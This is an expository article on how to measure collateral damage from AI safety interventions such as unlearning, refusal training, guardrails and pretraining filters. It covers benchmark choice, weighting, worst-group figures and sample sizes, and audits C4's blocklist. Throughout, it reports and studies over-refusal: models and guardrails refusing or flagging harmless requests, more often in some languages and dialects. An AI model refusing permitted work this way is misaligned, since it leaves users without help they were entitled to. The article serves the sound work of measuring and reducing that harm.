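# Choosing reference distributions for measuring collateral damage from safety interventions

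## Safety interventions and the claim of no quality loss

Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, scored 58.5% on a standard general-knowledge exam before researchers removed knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, and 57.4% afterwards. Its average grade on harmless questions built around keywords from the removed material fell from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10 (Ko, Just and colleagues, *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, 2025).

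Both results describe the same model. Developers who add a safety intervention, meaning any step intended to stop a model producing or enabling harm, usually publish the first kind of number and conclude that quality is unchanged. This is a claim about collateral damage, which is the loss of quality or access on content the intervention was not meant to affect. Nobody can measure this on all content, so developers pick a population of prompts, texts or images. Each kind of item in it has a weight, often one that nobody chose on purpose. This weighted population is the reference distribution, and the choice of distribution limits how informative the published number is.

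Safety interventions put adjacent content most at risk. This is legitimate content that is close in subject, wording or appearance to what the intervention targets. For example, an intervention against biological weapons could degrade a model's answer to a student's question about how viruses replicate, and one that stops an image generator from drawing nudes could degrade its medical illustrations of breasts.

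### When each intervention acts

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining), trains it further to behave as an assistant, and then releases it to users. Safety work happens at every stage.

A pretraining data filter is a rule or classifier that removes text or images before training starts. It might drop every web page containing a word from a blocklist, or every page that a small classifier scores as dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users who can fine-tune a model (continue training it on their own data) may put back the knowledge that the filter kept out.

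In refusal training, developers train a pretrained model on examples or human ratings that favour declining harmful requests. The model keeps the knowledge needed to answer those requests, so adversarial prompts can still extract it. The typical harm to legitimate users is over-refusal, in which the model refuses or hedges on a request that is safe to answer.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Li and colleagues picture a company doing this shortly before it serves the model to the public. The procedure needs a forget set, the examples it should remove, and a retain set, the examples it should preserve. Their own method, CUT, adjusts the model to minimise

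$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x)\rVert^2$$

*M(x)* stands for the internal activations on a text *x*, in either the original (frozen) model or the changed (updated) one. The forget term pushes activations on the forget set towards those of a model with a novice's knowledge of the subject. The retain term penalises any change in activations on the retain set, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

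The retain set is a kind of reference distribution that developers choose during training rather than at the test. Li and colleagues filled the forget set with the PubMed papers behind their biosecurity questions and with GitHub passages on hacking. They had gathered biology and computing text for the retain set, but used Wikitext, a general corpus, instead because CUT performed better when the two sets had little in common. As a result, the retain set explicitly protected general prose but gave introductory virology hardly any protection.

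Concept erasure is unlearning applied to an image generator, to remove an object, an artist's style or nudity. Many methods change the model's weights. Others leave the weights alone and step in each time the generator runs: Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, subtract the unwanted concept from the numerical representation of the prompt before image generation begins. Researchers in this field call the absence of collateral damage "locality", and Xiong and colleagues define it strictly. For every concept *c* outside the erased set,

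$$\lvert P(c \text{ appears after erasure}) - P(c \text{ appears before}) \rvert \le \epsilon$$

where ε is a small tolerance. The condition covers *every* other concept, one at a time. An average over everyday pictures, which is what most papers report as evidence of general quality, is a much weaker thing.

A guardrail acts last, while the model is in use. It is a separate classifier that flags or blocks the model's inputs or outputs. The figure that matters to harmless users is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a filter or guardrail flags:

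$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

The denominator contains whatever harmless items the tester collected, so the rate belongs to the guardrail and the collection together.

### The usual tests for language models

Evidence that a language model has kept its quality normally comes from benign benchmarks, which are standard tests of harmless material. MMLU, MT-Bench and TruthfulQA recur in work on unlearning.

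*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, the exam from the opening example. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and for graduate school admission. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The test is broad and has been a reasonable check that a model still has general knowledge. But it contains only exam questions, with no conversations or requests for help. A subject may have as few as 100 of the 14,079 questions in the test portion, about 0.7%. The model also never has to write anything, since graders take the letter to which it assigns the highest probability, so a model that can no longer explain a topic may still pick the right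 answer.

Li and colleagues broke the overall MMLU score down by subject. After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its accuracy in college biology and college computer science, but its accuracy fell sharply in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the target. They reported this as a sign that the method removes too much. Two unlearning papers from 2026, *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup*, still use overall MMLU accuracy to measure what the model has kept, alongside Li's test of hazardous knowledge.

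MT-Bench tests conversation with 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote the questions by hand for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another language model grades the answers. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, but the graders tested tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations, notes that MT-Bench is small, in English only and unsuited to assessing specialist expertise. Only ten of its questions are about science, so few if any can cover virology.

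TruthfulQA has a narrower purpose, so it is an odd choice as general evidence that a model has lost no quality. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. That is awkward in a test meant to detect models that have stopped being useful. For this reason, the benchmark also scores informativeness. It also has a multiple-choice version that measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers.

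Another problem is that three of the four unlearning methods that Ko and colleagues examined used TruthfulQA as their retain set. After unlearning, the TruthfulQA score rose for all three, from 56.0% to between 57.5% and 60.7%, while answers to adjacent questions got much worse. The score probably rose because unlearning had trained the models on the same material that was then used to test them.

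For pretraining data filters, and for changes to a base model generally, developers may also report perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Higher perplexity is worse. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of an even choice among 20 tokens. Computing perplexity requires no questions or answer key, so researchers can measure it on any text, including text from a group they are concerned about. However, a good perplexity on encyclopedia articles shows only that the model predicts encyclopedia articles well.

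The benchmarks are still useful for catching a model that an intervention has severely damaged. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one rival unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.00, and another lowered its MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 41.5%. Passing these benchmarks rules out broad damage, but the model may still be damaged in narrower ways.

### The usual tests for image generators

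Papers on concept erasure usually report two metrics, both measured on COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes from Flickr, a site where amateur photographers share pictures. They wanted objects that a four-year-old would recognise, and asked children aged four to eight to name what they saw around them. They settled on 91 types of object and dropped candidates for which they could not easily find more than 5,000 examples, so the collection leaves out rare objects by design.

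Paid online workers wrote the captions a year later. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, told them to describe the important parts of the scene, to leave out unimportant details and not to give people proper names. These rules are sensible for training a captioning system, but they make the captions less suitable for testing concept erasure, because people who want a particular style often ask for it by the artist's name, and the rules keep such names out. X-rays and microscope slides also fall outside the collection's scope.

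The photographs also sample people unevenly. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) labelled 28,315 people in COCO's 2014 validation images and found lighter-skinned people 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people, and men twice as common as women. Lighter-skinned men appeared 23 times as often as darker-skinned women. If an eraser aimed at nudity also distorted pictures of darker-skinned women, it would do most of its damage on the group COCO has the least data for.

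One of the two metrics is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. The tester generates images from COCO captions and runs both these and the real photographs through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort pictures into the categories of ImageNet, another large photo collection. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The tester then summarises each set of images by its mean μ and covariance Σ and computes

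$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{gen}} - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_{\text{real}}\,\Sigma_{\text{gen}}}$$

where "gen" marks the generated images and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower number means that the two sets are more alike. FID is a distance between whole sets, so no single picture gets a grade. It also inherits the limits of its network: *FLD+* (2024), which proposes a replacement, argues that metrics of this type work less well on content outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

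Even on COCO, a steady FID is weak evidence of steady quality. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, with more and more processing steps. Scores for the individual images improved while FID got worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from one direction in the 2,048-dimensional space, as the generated images drifted towards simple compositions with a single subject, unlike COCO's cluttered photographs. Lee and Kim conclude that engineers cannot accept a new sampling method just because it matches the old FID, since the pictures could be worse at the same low FID. They were writing about sampling and speed, but their argument also applies to concept-erasure papers that infer preserved quality from an unchanged FID.

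The other metric, CLIP score, measures how well an image matches its caption. CLIP is a model that converts images and text into vectors in a shared space. *CLIPScore* (2021) defines the score as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero and the result multiplied by 2.5 for readability. Unlike FID, it grades each image individually, so it can be averaged over any captions a tester chooses. Xiong and colleagues report that erasing artistic styles with their method caused no loss of FID or CLIP score on COCO. This is good evidence about everyday subjects such as buses and dogs, but a test would have to include neighbouring artists to show whether the method preserves their styles.

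### Three questions inside one claim

The usual evidence that a guardrail causes no quality loss is its refusal rate on a sample of real traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, describes a guardrail for the company's Claude models that did not significantly increase the refusal rate on free and paid consumer traffic. For every kind of intervention, a claim of "no quality loss" leaves open on what content, for which users, and compared with what baseline quality was preserved. A refusal rate on real traffic does not separate these three questions, even though such traffic looks like the best reference distribution available because it consists of what people really send.

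The content of the test questions alone can change the measured false positive rate by more than a factor of ten. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the same guardrail, reports a rate of 1.50% on MMLU's chemistry questions and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a more difficult science test, though both sets are harmless. A developer who tested only on MMLU would have missed the higher rate. The paper attributes the gap mostly to the classifier's limited grasp of technical material and finds that larger classifiers generally do better, so the damage may shrink with time.

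Measuring quality loss by user is different from measuring it by topic, because some users are more exposed than others. Someone who uses a chatbot for emails may never trigger the guardrail, while a graduate student in chemistry could trigger it every working day, and an average over all traffic combines the two. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest that companies keep an unrestricted model for approved users such as virology researchers. They also chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Language and dialect also matter, since two people can ask the same question in different words and a benchmark normally contains only one version.

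The baseline is easy to overlook. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites 0.38% as the first guardrail's refusal rate on production traffic, whereas Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the figure as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. Only the increase isolates the guardrail's effect on refusals. For unlearning, the natural baseline is the same model before the change. A pretraining data filter has no "before" model, so a developer who wants a baseline must pay to train a second model on the unfiltered data.

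Sometimes the more useful baseline is another system that gives similar protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences in a screening test. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins, a difference within the margin of error, and only 6.6% of the benign sequences. The comparison shows that a model can refuse about as many toxins as Sonnet with less than a fifth of its benign refusals, which would not be clear from Sonnet's results alone.

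## How an average hides concentrated damage

Suppose a new guardrail lowers scores on some measure of quality by 30 points for one group of users and by 0.1 points for everyone else. If that group makes up 2% of the test sample, the average loss is about 0.70 points. If it makes up 0.2%, the average loss is about 0.16 points, even though the same guardrail still lowers the group's scores by 30 points.

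Both figures come from one formula. Let *Q* be the reference distribution, $w_g(Q)$ the share of *Q* that belongs to group *g*, and $d_g$ the loss in that group. The measured damage is

$$D(Q)=\sum_g w_g(Q)\,d_g$$

If a group makes up 2% of the reference distribution and suffers damage of 30, while the rest suffers damage of 0.1, the average damage is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.698. A group can be a set of users, a topic, a language or an artist's style.

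The shares are never negative and they add up to one. Putting the largest $d_g$ in place of all the others can therefore only raise the sum or leave it unchanged, so for every possible *Q*

$$D(Q)\le \max_g d_g$$

The right-hand side is the worst-group damage, the largest loss any group suffers. The average cannot exceed it for any choice of test material, and is far below it for most choices.

The formula also shows that a small average loss can hide a large loss in a small group. If no group gained from the intervention, a group's loss can be as large as $D/w_g$. The unlearned Zephyr-7B from the opening example lost 1.1 points on MMLU overall, and each of the smallest MMLU subjects has about 0.7% of the questions. If four subjects of that size fell from 58.5% to the 25% expected from guessing, the overall score would drop by only 0.95 points.

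If some groups gain, the average no longer limits how much other groups can lose. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the same problem with artificial survey respondents, where a synthetic sample can match the population's mean but be wrong about every subgroup if the errors offset. Gains do occur after safety interventions. For example, some TruthfulQA scores rose after unlearning.

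Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to compare death rates between populations of different ages. They multiply the death rate at each age by that age's share of a "standard population" and add up the results. *Reflection on modern methods* (Thurber, Thandrayen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the comparison depends on the standard. In 2016, five Australian states and territories had 414 deaths per 100,000 Indigenous people and 665 per 100,000 non-Indigenous people. The Indigenous rate was lower overall, despite being higher in every age band, because the Indigenous population was much younger. After standardization, the Indigenous rate was 1.61 times the non-Indigenous rate using the official Australian standard, and 2.05 times using the Indigenous population as the standard.

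Raw refusal rates have the same weakness. A guardrail could refuse Spanish speakers more often than English speakers on every topic and still have a lower overall refusal rate for Spanish speakers, if they asked fewer chemistry questions. Changing the test set between two releases can also create an apparent trend when the guardrail's behavior hasn't changed. When US statisticians replaced their 1940 standard population with that of 2000, the ratio of Black to White death rates for 1995 fell from 1.6 to 1.4, although the deaths were the same.

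### Tests that never set off the intervention

A guardrail does nothing to a prompt that it does not flag. Its damage to a group is therefore a product,

$$d_g = t_g \times h_g$$

where $t_g$ is the chance that the guardrail engages on one of the group's prompts and $h_g$ is the average loss when it does. If it engages on 5% of pharmacology students' prompts and costs 60 points each time, the students lose 3 points on average. On a benchmark where it never engages, $t_g$ is zero and so is the product, whether $h_g$ is 1 point or 100. A developer who gets a zero from such a test has learned nothing about how bad the guardrail's mistakes are.

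Website experiments often have this problem, since most visitors never encounter the feature being tested. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes a popular solution, which is to measure the effect only among visitors who do encounter the feature, then multiply it by their share of all visitors. If 5% of visitors encounter the feature, the sampling variance falls about twentyfold, because the other 95% add noise but no effect. A guardrail's developer can do the same by logging every flag and having graders review only the flagged prompts.

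The product is exact for a guardrail but only approximate for refusal training and unlearning, which change the model's weights and so may slightly alter any answer. Even then, most of the damage can occur where the safety behaviour engages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared safety-trained models with copies that had lost their refusal behaviour, using a judge model to pick the more helpful answer. It measured the safety penalty in each language as the copy's win rate. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, Gemma-3's penalty averaged 19.3 points more in five other languages than in English. On ordinary instructions the gap was 6.2 points. For Qwen2.5 the gap was 10.9 points on the dangerous-looking prompts and −0.1 on ordinary instructions, so a tester who averaged over ordinary instructions alone would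 have found no extra penalty outside English. Even that −0.1 averages gaps that offset each other, from 7.1 points above English for Chinese to 4.9 below it for Arabic.

A low trigger rate is good only if the intervention still triggers on harmful prompts. In the same experiments, collateral damage to a third model, Qwen3, was on average 10.3 points lower outside English than in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety behaviour that often fails to start in those languages, which also leaves their speakers less protected.

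### Old gaps and new damage

A group can score badly after an intervention because it scored badly before. On a set of ordinary tasks that Yoon and colleagues ran, Llama-3.3 with its safety training intact scored 77.8 in English and 67.6 in Thai. A copy without refusals scored 77.1 and 66.4, so the safety training did not cause the ten-point gap between the languages.

The remedy is to compare changes. For a group *g* and a comparison group *r*,

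$$\text{extra damage to } g = (\text{before}_g-\text{after}_g)-(\text{before}_r-\text{after}_r)$$

For Thai compared with English, this is (66.4 − 67.6) − (77.1 − 77.8) = −0.5. On these tasks, the safety training did no extra harm to Thai speakers, and if anything left them half a point better off relative to English speakers.

The subtraction depends on an accurate "before" measurement. Yoon and colleagues had no access to the models as they were before safety training, so they made stand-ins by deleting from the weights an internal direction associated with refusal. This deletion might harm some languages more than others. On ordinary tasks, its effect in other languages differed from its effect in English by an average of 0.56 points for Llama-3.3 and 1.93 for Qwen2.5, which is small compared with the gaps on dangerous-looking prompts. They also trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model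 that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were about safety. The direction of such estimates seems more reliable than their size. For the Qwen3 family, both methods found the most damage from safety training in English, but the damage in Chinese was 1.8 points lower than in English by one method and 16.4 points lower by the other. Yoon and colleagues attribute this disagreement to heavier safety training in Chinese for the released model.

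Differencing can also understate damage when the starting score is low. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a model that starts at 32% in one language and 80% in another can lose only seven points in the first before it reaches guessing level, but 55 in the second. The measured damage may therefore be smallest for the speakers whom the model served worst beforehand.

### Ratios and differences

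Testers can express a change as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose a guardrail raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 4% for group A, and from 20% to 30% for group B. B is worse off by difference, with 10 extra refusals per 100 requests against A's 3, but A is worse off by ratio, since its refusal rate quadrupled while B's rose by half. If the tester counts answered requests instead of refused ones, B is worse off by ratio too, since it still gets 87.5% of the answers it got before (70/80), compared with 97% for A (96/99).

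Real filters behave like this too. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran safety filters for image generators on harmless prompts in standard American English and on versions of the same prompts in African American Vernacular English. NSFW-T flagged 15.58% of the standard prompts and 32.37% of the dialect ones, while LatentGuard flagged 3.79% and 8.08%. The increase for dialect prompts was 16.79 percentage points for NSFW-T, almost four times LatentGuard's 4.29. But the dialect rate was 2.08 times the standard rate for NSFW-T and 2.13 times for LatentGuard, so LatentGuard is very slightly worse when measured by ratio.

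Absolute and relative measures of a disparity can move in opposite directions for decades. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, report that the gap between Black and White infant mortality in the US shrank from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births in the second half of the twentieth century. Over the same period, the Black rate went from 64% above the White rate to 107% above it, because the White rate fell by a larger proportion. They advise evaluators to look at both measures.

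The difference between the two rates is a better headline figure for collateral damage than their ratio, because it counts requests that people lost and is what the weighted sum adds up. The ratio is a useful sign that a filter reacts to wording. A reader who has both rates can calculate either measure.

### How many cases a small group needs

Finding no failures in a small group is weak evidence that the group is safe. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

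$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Medical researchers call it the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 when a trial reports that a drug caused no harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, adds that it applies to subgroups as well. Suppose a guardrail refuses none of 3,000 harmless prompts. Its overall rate is probably below 0.1%. If only 30 of those prompts came from speakers of one dialect, the rate for those speakers could still be about 10%.

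Telling two rates apart takes more data than bounding one. The usual formula for the number of cases in each arm of a comparison is

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. For failure rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 cases per arm. If the group makes up 1% of the sample and the tester draws prompts at random, each arm needs about 76,500 prompts to include 765 from the group, which is more than five times the size of MMLU's test set.

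Running the same prompts through the model before and after the change makes the job easier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the measured difference between two models is less noisy when both answer the same questions, provided they tend to find the same questions hard:

$$\text{variance of the difference}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{before}}^2+\sigma_{\text{after}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{before}}\,\sigma_{\text{after}}}{n}$$

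Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each version's scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores and *n* is the number of questions. If the standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves both the variance and the number of questions needed. The scores of a model and its modified version should correlate more strongly than that. About 390 prompts run through both versions are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one in the best case, where every prompt that failed before the modification also fails after it. If a group makes up 1% of the sample, getting 390 prompts from it still takes about 39,000 random prompts, so random sampling remains a poor way to study small groups.

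Translations and paraphrases complicate the count, because a model tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong. MGSM, a maths test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. On Anthropic models, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated the 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 when he allowed for the grouping. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

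Researchers who break their results down by group often have too few cases in each one. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, estimated that it needed roughly 8,000 patients per subgroup to detect a five-point gap in its fairness measure. None of its 78 subgroups had that many. The median had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that the more precisely researchers define a group, the fewer people it contains, so the result may reflect the quirks of a few speakers. Statisticians can steady the estimates by borrowing information from similar groups, a technique called small area estimation that *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) brings to AI testing. The technique relies on a model of how groups resemble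 each other, so it is a poor fit when the concern is that one group differs from the rest.

### Choosing the weights

Even with perfect measurements of every $d_g$, somebody has to choose the weights. The invented figures below describe a guardrail on a chat service. The last column shows how many harmless messages per 100 the guardrail newly refuses.

| Group | Share of users | Share of messages | Share of new refusals | New refusals per 100 messages |
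|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 95% | 88% | 8% | 0.1 |
| Speakers of a minority dialect | 4% | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| Biology researchers | 1% | 10% | 87% | 10 |

Weighting the last column by users gives an average of 0.3, weighting by messages gives 1.1, and weighting by refusals gives 8.9. The worst-group figure is 10. A developer could publish any of these four figures without making an arithmetic error.

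Weighting by users counts each person equally, however much they type, and it suits a company that wants to know what a typical customer loses. But a small group barely affects the average, as in the opening example. This weighting also counts only current users, so if the guardrail drives the biologists away, their weight falls to zero and the average improves.

The easiest way to weight an average is by volume of content, as a refusal rate on production traffic does. This requires no knowledge of who the users are and measures the total number of requests lost, but it gives more weight to heavy users and automated jobs. For a pretraining data filter, volume means the number of documents or words, which depends on who publishes a lot online. A language with many speakers and few web pages gets a small weight even if its speakers rely on the model more than others do.

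Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a dial between counting people and counting groups. A language with $n_g$ speakers gets the weight

$$w_g=\frac{n_g^{\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{\tau}}$$

The parameter τ ranges from 1, where every speaker counts equally, to 0, where every language does. Near τ = 1, the languages that seem most in need of work are populous ones such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. At middle values they include Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and near zero they are languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. *GlobalBench* (2023), a leaderboard for language technology, uses τ = 0.4 as a compromise, though there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.3 or 0.6. At 0.4, a language with 100 times as many speakers as another gets 6.3 times the weight.

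Weighting by exposure concentrates on the people and topics that the intervention acts on, which is where the damage is and where each test case is most informative. However, the weights then depend on the intervention, so scores for two guardrails that flag different content are not comparable. The distortion can be large. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives the example of two groups in a 1:2 ratio among all users. If 10% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger encounter a new feature, the ratio among those affected is 1:10. An exposure-weighted figure also has to be multiplied by the trigger rate to show the scale of the damage, since a guardrail that makes three terrible mistakes a year would otherwise score very badly. Testers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the weights in advance, based on how close content is to the target rather than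 on what the guardrail flags.

A great advantage of the worst-group figure is that no average can exceed it. If no group loses more than 2 points, the average loss is at most 2 points under every weighting of those groups, so people who disagree about the weights can all accept the result. Padding the test with easy material also does not improve the figure. Some developers train classifiers to minimise it.

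Its main problem is statistical. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of the gaps between groups come out too high on average, because sampling noise alone pushes some groups to the extremes. Take 20 groups with an identical true failure rate of 2% and test 50 cases from each. The worst observed rate will average about 6%. For the variance between groups they give the exact inflation:

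$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

where *K* is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ the standard error for group *k*. After they corrected for this on a real income dataset, gaps that had looked statistically significant no longer did. They also warn against the easy fix of dropping small groups, which removes from the analysis the people it most concerns.

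A worst-group rule also faces an ethical objection, because it ignores how many people are in each group. Under this rule, a developer would spare ten people a loss of 11 points before sparing a million people a loss of 10. Researchers have asked people about such tradeoffs in health, and few hold so extreme a view. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, a survey with 440 usable responses, the median answers implied that a health gain for the poorest fifth is worth six to seven times the same gain for the richest fifth. That is far from both equal weights and caring only about the worst off. Whether people would say the same about access to a chatbot is unknown.

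Each weighting measures something different, so it is most useful to publish every group's loss with its error bar and let readers apply their own weights. Thurber and colleagues similarly recommend reporting death rates for each age band. The worst-group figure is also worth reporting next to the average, provided the tester named the groups beforehand and each has enough cases.

### Damage or the price of safety

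A developer may knowingly accept some loss on adjacent content. For example, making a model unlearn how to make a virus spread more easily will also deprive some vaccine researchers of useful answers. Measuring collateral damage therefore requires separating intended losses from unintended ones.

Even in standard tests, it is hard to tell collateral damage from intended refusals. One prompt in the set that Yoon and colleagues used asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. The benchmark counts it as harmless. Llama-3.3 refused, the copy without refusals listed devices and their ingredients, and the judge rated the second answer much better. A history teacher would probably agree, but a safety team might reply that the refusal was meant to withhold how the explosives were made. The judge was instructed to consider only helpfulness, so anything the safer model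 withheld counted as a loss.

Comparing methods that prevent the same amount of harm settles some of these disputes. If one method causes a smaller loss, the other's extra loss was unnecessary. Yoon and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that much of the loss they measured is collateral damage from safety training designed around English. Their best case is Gemma-3, whose safety training cut the rate of unsafe answers by 78.4 points in English and 77.5 in Chinese but reduced helpfulness by 16.1 points more in Chinese. For Qwen2.5, the extra loss in Chinese was 5.6 points, again with about equal protection. But Llama-3.3 and Qwen3 lost less helpfulness in Chinese than in English, so the argument holds only for some models.

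The same test applies to dialects. When a filter passes a harmless request in standard English but blocks the same request in another dialect, the block cannot be necessary for safety, because the filter already allows that content. Comparing differently worded versions of the same request is therefore one of the clearest ways to identify damage.

Topics are harder to judge because a question about viral replication and one about viral enhancement differ in risk. Losses on a topic have to be compared with those under the best available alternative, which changes over time. A loss that was unavoidable in 2024 may be avoidable with a better classifier in 2026, and it then counts as damage. A researcher who gets no answer is affected the same way whether or not the loss was intended, which is a reason to publish intended losses too, on a separate line. The developer should list the topics that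 belong on that line before running the test, so that bad results can't be relabeled as intended afterwards.

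## Audits of what text filters remove

The easiest way to look for collateral damage from a pretraining data filter is to run the filter over real text and count what it flags. This doesn't require training a model, and the sample can include hundreds of millions of web pages, so even a group that wrote 0.1% of them supplies plenty of cases. The main obstacle is access to the filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts, and that recent reports describe the filtering only in general terms. Auditors have therefore worked mostly with a few public filters, some of them old.

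### The C4 blocklist

C4 is a large collection of English web text that developers have used to train models such as T5. It comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One cleaning step removed every page containing any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. The list was first made to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

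In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the C4 corpus with and without its blocklist filter. The filter reduced the number of pages by 7.6%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the amount of text by 21%, from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The reduction in text was larger presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English and 7.2% of everything else.

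The list removed much material it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages. Other clusters were about medicine, law, religion or infant care. Of the identity terms they examined, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. They read small samples of the removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were arguably fair targets, but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

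The dialect figures depend on the accuracy of the classifier, which was trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three linguistically trained native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that the classifier had assigned to their dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier's probability was between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those where it was above 90%. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. So part of the 42% probably comes from the blocklist removing pages about rap.

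That is unlikely to explain the whole skew. Deas and colleagues also ran a detector for grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and every construction was rarer after the blocklist. Their page counts, from the same dialect classifier, imply a removal rate of 37%, fairly close to the original 42%. The overall loss of 7.6% reveals little about this removal because pages labelled African American English made up only about 0.11% of the corpus before the blocklist in their counts, so losing 42% of them adds less than 0.05 points to the total.

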